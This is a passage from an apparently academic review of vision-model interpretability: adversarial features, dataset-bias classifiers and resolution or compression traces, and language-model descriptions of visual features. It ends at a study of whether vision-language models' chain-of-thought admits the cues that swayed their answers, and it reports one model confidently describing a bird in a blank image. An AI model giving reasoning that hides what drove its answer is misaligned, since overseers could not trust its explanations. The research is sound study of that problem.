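Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less crowding. Elimadi trained small networks on artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four settings, while the normally trained network kept all 100 features at two of them.

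The link is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. These networks only had to reconstruct their input, so there were no labels for a feature to predict, and "non-robust" meant faint. The permitted perturbation was also several times larger than any value a faint feature could take, so a network trained against it was unlikely to keep those features.

### Small parts of visible things

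*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) offers the most hope of describing non-robust features in words. It distinguishes features that respond to accidents of the dataset from those that respond to small parts of something visible, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. A tiny change to an image could trigger a whisker detector without drawing anything a person would call a whisker, so the perturbation would look meaningless even though the feature normally detects whiskers.

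To test whether such entangled features exist, Springer and colleagues combined the two experiments of 2019. They trained a network on relabelled pictures, from which it should learn only non-robust features, and tested it on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should do no better than guessing.

With random new labels, it scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With a fixed rule for changing labels, which keeps visible features from helping, the score fell to between 11% and 14%. On a set of nine ImageNet classes, the score was 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing.

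The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test relies on robustified pictures being free of non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues concluded that such pictures still contain these features, which the network could have recognized directly. To explain this, they cite earlier evidence of entanglement, including work by Springer and colleagues, which suggests that robust features may be built out of non-robust ones. Alternatively, the procedure for making the pictures may be imperfect. Whiskers and noses are only illustrations, because Springer and colleagues did not identify what any particular feature responds to.

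### What people notice

If non-robust features overlap with things people see, people might be slightly sensitive to them. Gamaleldin Elsayed and others reported in 2018 that they could alter photographs to mislead people who had little time to look. Zhou and Firestone (2019) used images that look like nonsense to people but that networks label with confidence. According to Buckner, people asked to guess which labels a computer would give did better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks do capture what things look like to people, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

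Many of those patterns were plainly visible, so the result is weak evidence about faint perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested subtler changes by showing people two altered versions of a photograph and asking, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the photograph showed something else.

This result is evidence against the idea that all such patterns exist only inside networks, because people don't share a network's weights. It doesn't show that people have a concept of the pattern. They can make a forced choice from a vague impression, and a slight preference over many trials can be real even if each choice feels like a guess. The word "cat" also comes from the experimenter, and it names the class rather than the cue. In a better test, experimenters would ask people what made one version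 more cat-like, give their phrase to somebody else, and see whether that person could use it to sort new pictures.

### What a description would have to refer to

Suppose a perturbation changes a network's answer from "dog" to "cat", and somebody wants to describe what changed. If the perturbation exploits a pattern in the data, the description must identify something that appears more often in photographs of cats than in other photographs. The description could be a phrase or a list of 10,000 signs, and anyone could check it on new photographs without access to the network.

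The description of an artefact would have to name what left the trace, such as a lens, a file format or a step in the network's calculations. Ordinary technical words may be enough, as they are for "lens flare", but calling the artefact "a feature of cats" would be wrong.

Explaining interference requires describing which features the network stores, how much their directions overlap, and which of them the perturbation activates. Each of these features might have a simple name, but no phrase about cats would describe the sum of them. The description might also be wrong for another network, unless that network arranged its features in the same way. A flaw like those Nakkiran constructed is even more specific, because it concerns a single trained network.

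A description of an entangled feature would need to name the visible thing and the aspect of it that the network measures. "Whiskers" would be a good start, but the perturbed dog has no new whiskers, so the description would also need to include the faint property of whiskers that the perturbation imitates.

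## Telling which dataset an image came from: a semantic story and a resolution cue

A description can name a real difference between two sets of photographs even if a classifier uses something else to tell them apart. This problem arose with networks that learned to tell which dataset a picture came from. Language models described the datasets in terms of outdoor scenes, people and product pictures. Later experiments suggested that the networks also respond to the original picture's size, which leaves faint traces after resizing.

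### Naming the dataset

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced the task in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They reasoned that datasets should be hard to tell apart if they were fair samples of the visual world. A simple classifier did much better than chance on the datasets of the time.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three much larger collections. YFCC has 100 million pictures from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the internet, and DataComp has a billion pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million pictures from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It named the right dataset 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It can't have done this by memorizing pictures, because the test pictures were new. When Liu and He trained networks to tell apart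 three sets drawn at random from YFCC alone, the networks could memorize small sets but did no better than chance on new pictures.

People find it hard to tell which dataset an image came from. Twenty volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, each sorted 100 images and could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. A network with 7,000 weights, compared with 25 million in ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

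Liu and He corrupted all the training and test pictures to disrupt any faint traces of file compression or colour processing that the networks might be detecting. Accuracy was still 75.1% with strong noise, 78.1% with strong blur, and 78.4% when they reduced the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the networks use more than low-level traces.

Liu and He also found that a network trained to tell which dataset an image came from had learned something about objects. A simple classifier using the network's activations identified ImageNet classes 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% using activations from a network with random weights. Networks trained without any labels did far better, reaching 68% or more. Liu and He acknowledged that they did not know exactly what the networks had picked up.

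### Describing the difference in words

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to answer that question in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They altered the pictures to keep only some of the information, then trained a new network on each altered version. Their reference network, which they trained for less time than Liu and He trained theirs, scored 82.0% on the original pictures.

| What the network received | Accuracy (%) |
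| --- | --- |
| Original pictures | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only (high-pass filter) | 79.2 |
| Pictures rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Gradual changes only (low-pass filter) | 70.4 |
| Maps of which kind of object is where | 69.8 |
| Long captions | 66.1 |
| Short captions | 63.8 |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |

The autoencoder is a network that encodes a picture as a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. Zeng and colleagues thought this might remove traces of compression and resizing, and took the small drop in accuracy as a sign that such traces matter less than content. But the autoencoder keeps a sixteenth as many numbers as the picture has colour values, which may be enough to preserve some traces.

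Accuracy also stayed at about 80% when they cut the pictures into tiles 16 pixels wide and shuffled them. A tile that small can show a bit of sky or cloth, but not a crowd at a concert. The result is therefore consistent with the model relying on either local content or traces that occur all over a picture.

The captions are better evidence that the datasets differ in content. The vision-language model LLaVA wrote a paragraph about each image, and a language model trained on these paragraphs identified the correct dataset 66.1% of the time. The language model received only the text, so it couldn't have used traces in the pixels.

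Zeng and colleagues then used the long captions to describe the datasets. They first ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same captions. It produced groups such as "scene, water, sky, trees" for YFCC, and "logo" and "design" appeared in groups for both CC and DataComp.

Next, they gave GPT-4o 360 captions, 120 from each dataset, and asked for two distinctive patterns per dataset. The prompt called the datasets "distribution 1", "2" and "3" so that the model could not draw on what it had read about them. They repeated this ten times with new captions, then had GPT-4o condense the 20 patterns for each dataset into five points. According to these points, YFCC is full of outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has single objects, digital graphics and plain backgrounds, and CC has some of both.

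Several checks supported the descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model produced similar descriptions from the captions. LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether they had a white background, and the answers differed between the datasets as expected. VisDiff, a separate method that proposes differences from captions and scores them against the pictures, also associated YFCC with people and outdoor activities, and DataComp with products. After seeing examples, GPT-4o sorted new captions by dataset with 52.9% accuracy. But all these checks concern the datasets, and none involves the image classifier.

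### Traces of the original size

Image networks usually take pictures of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels. To enlarge a picture of 100 by 100 pixels to that size, a program creates about five pixels for every original one by blending neighbours, which makes the result smooth. Shrinking a picture of 640 by 640 pixels keeps edges sharp and can add jagged patterns. The two pictures end up the same size but differ in their fine detail.

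Liu and He noted that resizing and cropping prevent a network from using an image's original size directly. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the network can still use the traces that resizing leaves. They found that the three datasets contain different mixtures of picture sizes. DataComp dominates among pictures around 100 pixels across, and CC is the most common among those around 640 pixels. They trained three networks of different designs, which named the dataset correctly 84% to 87% of the time. Most errors were on pictures whose sizes are common in more than one dataset.

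This pattern is only a correlation, since small pictures may also show different things from large ones. Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore ran three experiments.

In the first, a program drew abstract textures with no recognizable content, 1,000 at 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 by 640. The networks labelled between 746 and 831 of the small textures "DataComp" and between 493 and 571 of the large ones "CC". If the networks relied only on content, the textures' size should have made no difference.

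The second experiment shrank every picture to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, so that all went through the same last step. The networks' accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. The shrinking must have removed some traces of the original size, but it also removed fine detail from the content. Liu and He's pictures of 64 by 64 pixels had even less detail, yet their network, trained on a hundred times as many pictures, scored 78.4%.

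For the third, they resized each picture to 224 pixels and back, then subtracted the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the resizing traces alone can identify the dataset. But for a large picture, the difference consists of the fine detail lost in resizing, including the edges of objects, so some content remains. A picture smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing, so its difference image should be nearly blank. The procedure therefore probably makes the original's size more obvious than ordinary resizing does.

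The textures are the best evidence of the three because they contain no people, products or scenery. They show that traces of size can influence these networks when an image has no such content, but not how much the same traces matter in a photograph full of content.

### Is clustering too weak a test?

Saleknia and Sabokrou also wanted to measure how much the datasets differ in content alone. They used DINOv2, which is less sensitive to traces of processing than many other encoders. They reduced its activations for each picture to 20 numbers, then used an algorithm to sort the pictures into three groups by similarity, without using the dataset labels. Finally, they matched the groups to the datasets to give the highest accuracy.

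To test whether this method ignores traces, they enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that adds plausible fine detail, then tried to tell the enlarged versions from the originals. The table compares clustering with two methods that learn from the correct answers, with all figures in percentages.

| Method | Naming the three datasets | Original or enlarged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 |
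| Clustering | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Simple classifier on DINOv2's activations | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Retraining the last stage of DINOv2 | 85.7 | 95.4 |

Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the 47.0% as near chance and conclude that most of the reported difference in content disappears once the method can't learn from dataset labels. The same procedure recovered the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 81.8% accuracy, so it finds differences in content when they are large. A bigger version of DINOv2 raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 96.4% but did not improve accuracy on the three datasets.

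Clustering may still miss real differences in content. Suppose two datasets differ in nine unrelated traits, such as whether a picture shows people, text or the sky. Each trait occurs in 60% of the pictures in one dataset and 40% in the other. Sorting the pictures by a single trait gives 60% accuracy. A classifier that has learned which dataset each trait is more common in can go with the majority of the nine, and it will be right 73% of the time. A clustering program works without dataset labels, so it will probably split the pictures along the most conspicuous division instead of combining the traits this way. It could do worse than the classifier even if the pictures contained no traces of size.

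The check with enlarged pictures has the same weakness. A simple classifier could detect the enlargement from DINOv2's activations, but the clusters didn't reflect it. That is an advantage if the aim is to ignore traces, but clustering would also miss an equally subtle difference in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten clusters and found no steady improvement in how well they matched the datasets, but pictures from the web probably fall into far more than ten kinds.

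The caption experiment suggests that clustering underestimates the difference in content. A language model given only LLaVA's paragraphs reached 66.1%, well above the 47.0% from clustering. Different training data and encoders may explain part of the gap, but the content clearly contains more information about the dataset than the three groups capture.

Saleknia and Sabokrou agree that some differences in content are real. Among the pictures that clustering had matched to the right dataset, they saw people, clothes and interiors in CC, commercial pictures of objects in DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles in YFCC. They wrote three prompts for each theme and had CLIP choose the best-fitting prompt for each picture. Between 84% and 86% of the pictures from each dataset fitted the theme proposed for it.

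These percentages describe only the correctly matched pictures, and those from each dataset all come from a single cluster. Pictures in a cluster are similar by design, so a shared theme is unsurprising. Still, the themes for YFCC and DataComp agree with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o associated people mainly with YFCC, whereas Saleknia and Sabokrou associated them with CC. Both could be right if YFCC has more groups outdoors and CC has more portraits and fashion pictures. The word "people" is too vague to distinguish the datasets, and as Liu and He point out, all three contain pictures of people.

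### True of the data or used by the model

GPT-4o's descriptions appear to be true of the data, so someone who wants to build a more varied dataset can use them as they are, for instance by adding outdoor scenes to DataComp. But explaining why the classifier answered "YFCC" requires evidence that the outdoor scenes affected its answer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws this distinction for methods that divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs, and argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose.

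Zeng and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence about the classifier itself. One comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a prediction. The highlighted parts included a herd of elephants, a table and chair, and a pen, so Zeng and colleagues say the classifier "might have leveraged" information about objects. But a heat map shows only where the evidence is. Resizing changes edges and fine patterns more than blank areas, so a network that detected traces of resizing might also focus on the elephants instead of the sky.

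Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give a more general reason for caution. They trained models to rely on misleading cues planted in the data, then tested whether common explanation methods would reveal those cues to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods of the same type as Grad-CAM also sometimes indicated a planted cue that the model did not use.

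Zeng and colleagues also calculated, for each kind of object, what share of its pictures came from a single dataset. The higher this share was, the more accurate the classifier tended to be on pictures of that object. One would expect this if the classifier used objects, but picture size might also explain it. The kinds of object most concentrated in one dataset come mainly from YFCC, and Saleknia and Sabokrou found that YFCC, whose pictures vary little in size, is the easiest of the three datasets to identify. A classifier that used only size might therefore also do well on those objects.

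GPT-4o never had access to the classifier, so it would have written the same points about the same captions even if the classifier had used only size. Offering those points as the reason for the classifier's answers is therefore rationalizing, even if the classifier does use some of the content they describe. Liu and He's volunteers had already used much the same words, including "people" and "scenery" for YFCC and "white background" for DataComp, and they reached only 45.4% accuracy.

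The evidence for size is also incomplete. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained their own networks on pictures resized directly to 224 pixels. Both earlier studies first shrank any picture whose shorter side was over 500 pixels, which made large pictures more alike in size. Both reported that the shrinking hardly affected accuracy. The earlier networks may therefore have relied less on size than the later ones.

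A researcher could settle much of this by saving a CC photograph at several sizes and running the classifier on each version. If the answer changed from "CC" to "DataComp" as the picture got smaller, size would be part of the explanation. Training a new network on pictures of the same original size from all three datasets would also help, by showing how much accuracy remained. None of the three papers reports either test.

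Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on file compression in *Fake or JPEG?*, a study of networks that tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. In a popular training set for these networks, the photographs are JPEG files, while the generated pictures are in a format that loses no detail. They took uncompressed photographs of faces and changed only the compression. One detector recognized 80.5% of them as real when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector was treating compression itself as a sign that a picture was real. Compression can't have helped by erasing the marks of an image generator, because all the pictures were real.

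Datasets with this flaw are still in use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection in which the compression settings stored at the start of each file are enough to tell real pictures from generated ones.

The size of a picture has an ordinary name, and two of Liu and He's volunteers listed "high resolution" as a sign of YFCC, while one listed "low resolution" for CC. GPT-4o was unlikely to suggest resolution because it worked from captions, and a caption of a bedroom mentions the bed and the desk but not the file's width in pixels.

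### Camera and compression traces in CLIP

Other steps in a picture's history also leave traces. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for them in 47 image encoders. They altered ImageNet pictures in known ways and trained a simple classifier to identify the alteration from an encoder's activations. With encoders that learned from captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy in telling which of six compression settings, three amounts of sharpening or three amounts of resizing had been used. Accuracy was generally lowest with encoders that learned from images alone.

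The activations also contain traces of the camera, which are artefacts in Buckner's sense. Photographers choose different equipment for birds and for kitchens, so the classifier could infer the camera from the content of the picture. To rule this out, Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognize objects. The classifier still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30% of the time for some, compared with 11% by guessing.

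Such traces can interfere with recognizing the content. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture using the labels of the pictures most similar to it, as measured by an encoder. Accuracy dropped sharply for some encoders when pictures of the wrong classes had the same compression as the test picture and pictures of the right class did not. The opposite arrangement also changed accuracy noticeably. Both arrangements are extreme cases. When the compression varied at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

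They found the same problem with cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. Some encoders found the match almost every time when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the search picture, but the success rate could drop below 85% when they came from the same type. The encoders had placed some pictures of different things closer together than two pictures of the same thing, apparently because the same type of camera took them.

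LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, so such traces might have influenced the wording of the captions that Zeng and colleagues used. Nobody has shown this, and any effect is probably small compared with that of the images' content.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that encoders learn these traces because the traces help to predict labels and captions. In a large collection of web pictures, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test the idea, the researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often a picture got its class's setting instead of a random one. A ResNet-50 trained on the pictures relied more on compression when more of them had their class's setting. It did better on new pictures with the same link between class and compression,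 but a strong link made it worse on the original test pictures. In the original ImageNet, this link is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so compression probably has only a small influence on ordinary classifiers.

The traces may be stronger in medical images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could identify almost perfectly which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so the result alone doesn't show which of these differences the network detected.

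Saleknia and Sabokrou expect that if researchers suppress one trace, networks will switch to another. Stojnić and colleagues got more encouraging results when they added a layer to several encoders and trained it to hide the compression setting. This also made the encoders less sensitive to resizing and to the camera. Blurring training pictures, changing their colours and turning some of them grey had a similar effect, and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. Hermann and colleagues had found that colour changes and blur also push networks from texture towards shape, so reduced sensitivity to camera and compression traces may not be the only reason for the improvement on sketches.

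## How language models describe what vision models respond to

GPT-4o described YFCC and DataComp from captions, with no information about the classifier. Researchers give other explainers more information. They show the explainer the images that most strongly activate one internal feature of a vision model, or they activate the feature artificially and ask for a description of the result. They also ask vision-language models to explain their own answers. All of these methods produce fluent sentences, and recent experiments have started to measure how far those sentences can be trusted.

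### From top images to one sentence

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions. Each direction is treated as one feature, and its weight is that feature's activation.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, put such features into words and score the result as follows:

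1. Run a collection of photographs through an image encoder and pick the ten that activate the feature most.
2. Cut each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for every tile.
3. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions from five of the photographs, along with the feature's activation on each tile from 0 to 10. Ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give Gemma its own answer and the captions from the other five photographs and five random ones. Have it predict the activation on each of these 160 tiles.
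5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are useless.

One example comes from an encoder applied to photographs of birds. Gemma described the feature as responding mainly to green vegetation, and this description scored 0.76, which is high for this method. But it omits the sky, even though the data given to Gemma included a tile of blue and white sky with an activation of 6, the same as a leaf tile and higher than a grassy field tile, which had 5. "The surroundings of a bird" would cover all three tiles, but it would also cover a tile of calm water in the test pictures, which had an activation of only 2. Perhaps no short phrase fits this feature well, but Gemma's answer doesn't indicate that.

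In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use images instead of captions. They show a vision-language model the five images that activate a feature most and mark where the feature is active in each one. The "masks" version covers all the inactive patches, while the "heatmaps" version leaves the whole image visible and tints the active patches green.

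### Prompts that leave no room for "no concept fits"

The prompt determines what kind of description the language model can give. Chiaburu and colleagues tell Gemma to identify "the common visual concept" in one sentence. Ferrando and colleagues ask for "a single, clear sentence" describing the element in all the images, and they have the explainer begin with "The highlighted element in the image is a". In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o-mini complete the phrase "this neuron activates for" in one short sentence and tell it to "be specific; no hedging".

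None of these prompts gives the explainer the option to answer that the images have nothing in common, or that they share something it can't name. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the explainer has to omit one of them or use a term vague enough to cover both. Ferrando and colleagues encourage the vaguer term by telling the explainer to favour a more general interpretation. Chiaburu and colleagues counted the words in their explanations and found that most of the frequent ones were rather generic.

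In a small check, Ferrando and colleagues gave three sizes of the vision-language model Gemma 3 a blank white image and the usual prompt, without activating any feature. The two smaller versions described an empty white space, so the prompt doesn't make a false answer inevitable. The largest version, which wrote most of the explanations in the study, described a stylized bird in flight with curved wings and a streamlined body. This description is as specific and unhedged as any description of a real feature. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. They report only one output for each version, so it isn't known how often this happens.

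People can face the same restriction. Chiaburu and colleagues gave 21 volunteers a version of the task with two features, one for bare branches and one for water. They excluded five whose answers for both features were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". This was reasonable because most of the others found the branches and the water. But for a feature that has no name, "I don't know" might be the best answer available, and the same rule would exclude people for giving it.

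### Steering a feature on a blank image

Top images show only what tends to be present when a feature is active. Ferrando and colleagues' main proposal is to activate the feature themselves, which researchers call steering. They give the vision-language model a white image. Then they take the encoder's activations h at every position in one layer and add the feature's direction d:

h → h + α · d.

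The number α, chosen by trying values on 500 features, sets the strength of the change. The language model then receives the encoder's altered output and describes the image as usual. If d is the direction for branches, the description should mention branches even though the image contains none.

To check whether the descriptions depended on the feature, they repeated this on 1,000 features with random directions of the same length, and again with directions belonging to other features. An image generator drew what each description mentioned, and they measured how strongly the images activated the original feature. The average was 0.353 with the right directions and 0.008 with either kind of wrong direction, so the language model was not just writing descriptions that would suit any feature.

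Steering is an intervention, but it tests how the language model interprets the direction, which may differ from what activates the feature in photographs. It also activates the feature everywhere in the image at once, which a real photograph would rarely do. This may be why descriptions from steering did somewhat worse than those from top images on most measures. One measure is the chance that a drawing based on the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does. For a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, this was 68% with steering, 72% with masked top images and 79% with heatmaps. The best results came from steering the feature while also giving the explainer the top images, which reached 84% on this measure with heatmaps.

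Larger language models gave better descriptions of the same steered features. Steering also brought out more low-level features, such as surface patterns, and a few that are hard to point to in a single picture. One feature's description mentions a blurred background that creates a sense of depth.

### Background features that explainers called animals

In one example from Ferrando and colleagues, the explainer saw the top images and described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. If the feature responds to branches, the first description wrongly attributes the response to the bird. The mistake is understandable, because many ImageNet photographs of branches are photographs of birds. Classifiers exploit the same association between object and scene.

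To see how common this is, they first measured how well each description matched the place where the feature was active. A segmentation program marked the part of the picture that fitted the description, and they computed

overlap = area both marked and active / area marked or active.

The researchers then selected the 300 features for which steering and the top-image method differed most in overlap. Gemma 3 sorted the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other", and the researchers counted the features whose description was in "background" under steering but in "animal" under the top-image method.

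With heatmaps, they report 125 such features for Gemma 3, or 47.7%. But 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the rate they give for the same count in InternVL3, so either the count or the percentage for Gemma 3 must be a misprint. With masks, the count fell to 23, or 7.7%. Covering the rest of the picture evidently makes the model much less likely to describe the animal.

The 300 features are the ones on which the methods disagreed most, so the share among all features could be far lower. The comparison also treats steering's "background" as the correct answer, so it could not count any errors by steering. The overlap measure gives some independent support, because Ferrando and colleagues found that the background descriptions in this group often matched the active region well. A fairer estimate would start from randomly chosen features and have people judge what each responds to.

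Across all features, heatmaps nevertheless scored higher than masks on the test with generated drawings, at 79% against 72% for Gemma 3. One likely reason is that a generator told to draw a bird on a branch also draws the branch. If the feature responds to the branch, a description that wrongly names the bird still passes the test. The overlap measure is stricter because it depends on where the described thing is, and masks did slightly better on it.

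### What a good score shows

Descriptions of vision features often score badly. Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and photo collection, and the average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A low average could mean that the features have no simple description, that the captions omitted the relevant detail, that Gemma missed the pattern, or that Gemma found it but predicted the activations badly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not separate these causes.

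They compared this score with other common measures of how interpretable an autoencoder's features are, and found little agreement. One alternative measure is the similarity among the images that activate a feature. By that measure, the encoder's original neurons were more interpretable than the autoencoder's features at all four layers they examined, but the prediction score gave the opposite result at all four.

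Gemma's scores agreed to some extent with those of the volunteers, who predicted activations from their own explanations. The correlation over 14 images was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. But both features in that study had obvious names, so the result is weak evidence of how the score behaves when no word fits the feature.

A high score also proves little. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the whole procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the random versions. A large language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked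 words in new texts had activated that feature.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clearer in small models and narrower in large ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

Descriptions of features in a random network can be accurate, because such a network still passes on much of its input, including which word it has received. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words. Such features are easy to describe and predict. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A good score is therefore evidence that the description matches the feature's activations, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it.

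These experiments covered only language models. A random image encoder might also contain features that respond to a colour or to brightness, but that needs testing. Ferrando and colleagues added their random directions to a normally trained encoder, so those directions can't substitute for this control.

Another weakness is that a language model may predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. A language model, acting as the simulator, tried to predict the classifier's answers. The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier got half of them right and half wrong, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

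On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the class names. They had no explanation and no examples of the classifier's answers. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Many of the same texts apparently mislead both the language model and the classifier. Explanations improved the predictions only slightly for three of the four simulators and made them worse for the fourth. In one case, the average scores were identical even though one method had linked the class "dentist" to words about professors and faculty, and another had linked it to dentistry and teeth.

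Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from solving the task by itself, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that did only this, for example by telling the simulator that Class 0 goes with the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

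Scores for internal features may have the same problem, since a simulator could predict some activations just from what vision models generally respond to. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions between tiles, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero. This shows that the score depends on the captions, but testing whether it also depends on the description would require giving the simulator a description of another feature. Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test by steering with other features' directions, and the wrong descriptions failed.

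A description's score also depends on the examples used to test it. Batra and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini a description of a feature and several image-question pairs, some that strongly activate the feature and others chosen at random, and ask which pairs match the description. The description "facing direction relations" scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed matches and false ones. Few random questions are about which way something faces, so a vaguer description, such as "questions about position", might have scored nearly as well.

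### Testing descriptions with generated images

Some newer methods test a description before accepting it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, begin by setting aside neurons that have no clear preference. For each remaining neuron, they crop the active regions from its top 20 images and sort the crops into groups, because one neuron may respond to several things. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-fitting entries from a fixed list of concepts. An image generator then draws pictures of each concept, and the researchers compute the neuron's activation rate:

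activation rate = generated pictures that strongly activate the neuron / all generated pictures.

"Strongly" means more than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

The images that most strongly activated one neuron in a ResNet-18 fit both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", so an explainer limited to one sentence might have chosen either. Pictures generated from the two phrases gave a reason to prefer the second, with an activation rate of 98% compared with 26% for the first.

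For a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an older method that also uses CLIP to match neurons with concepts. However, the 86.3% excludes every description that scored below the initial average. Without this exclusion, their method scored 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with 57.9%, although leaving out the neurons without a clear preference still raises it.

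Discarding descriptions allows the procedure to end without one, which the one-sentence prompts don't allow. Ferrando and colleagues applied a similar filter when they mapped Gemma 3's features. For each feature, they took the best of the descriptions from three methods and kept it only if it met minimum scores for overlap and for activation by generated images. About 5,000 of 7,690 features passed, so none of the methods adequately described roughly a third of them. Some of those features may have a good name that the methods missed.

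A generated picture of a curly dense coat will usually include the dog, so a high activation rate doesn't show whether the coat or the rest of the poodle causes the activation. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the coat. The test also depends on what the generator can draw. On satellite photographs, which look very different from the generated versions, the average rate fell to 75.5%.

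Even a correct description doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Ji and colleagues tested this by switching off a neuron in ResNet-50 that they describe as responding to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mainly on cats and related animals. The network therefore uses the neuron to recognize cats, though the result would probably have been the same if the neuron responded to whiskers.

### Models that explain their own answers

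Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal the cue they used better than an outside explainer could. To test this, researchers add a cue that they control and check whether the model mentions it.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Each object had a coloured box around it. They made two versions of every question, one in which an added cue pointed to the right answer and one in which it pointed to the wrong one. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint, an asterisk next to an option, or the order of the options. Others were in the image, such as a written hint, a thicker box around one object, or whether the object was on the left or the right. The cue's influence is

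accuracy gap = accuracy with the helpful cue − accuracy with the misleading cue.

Where the gap was statistically significant, they looked at the questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning in these cases as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or not mentioning it.

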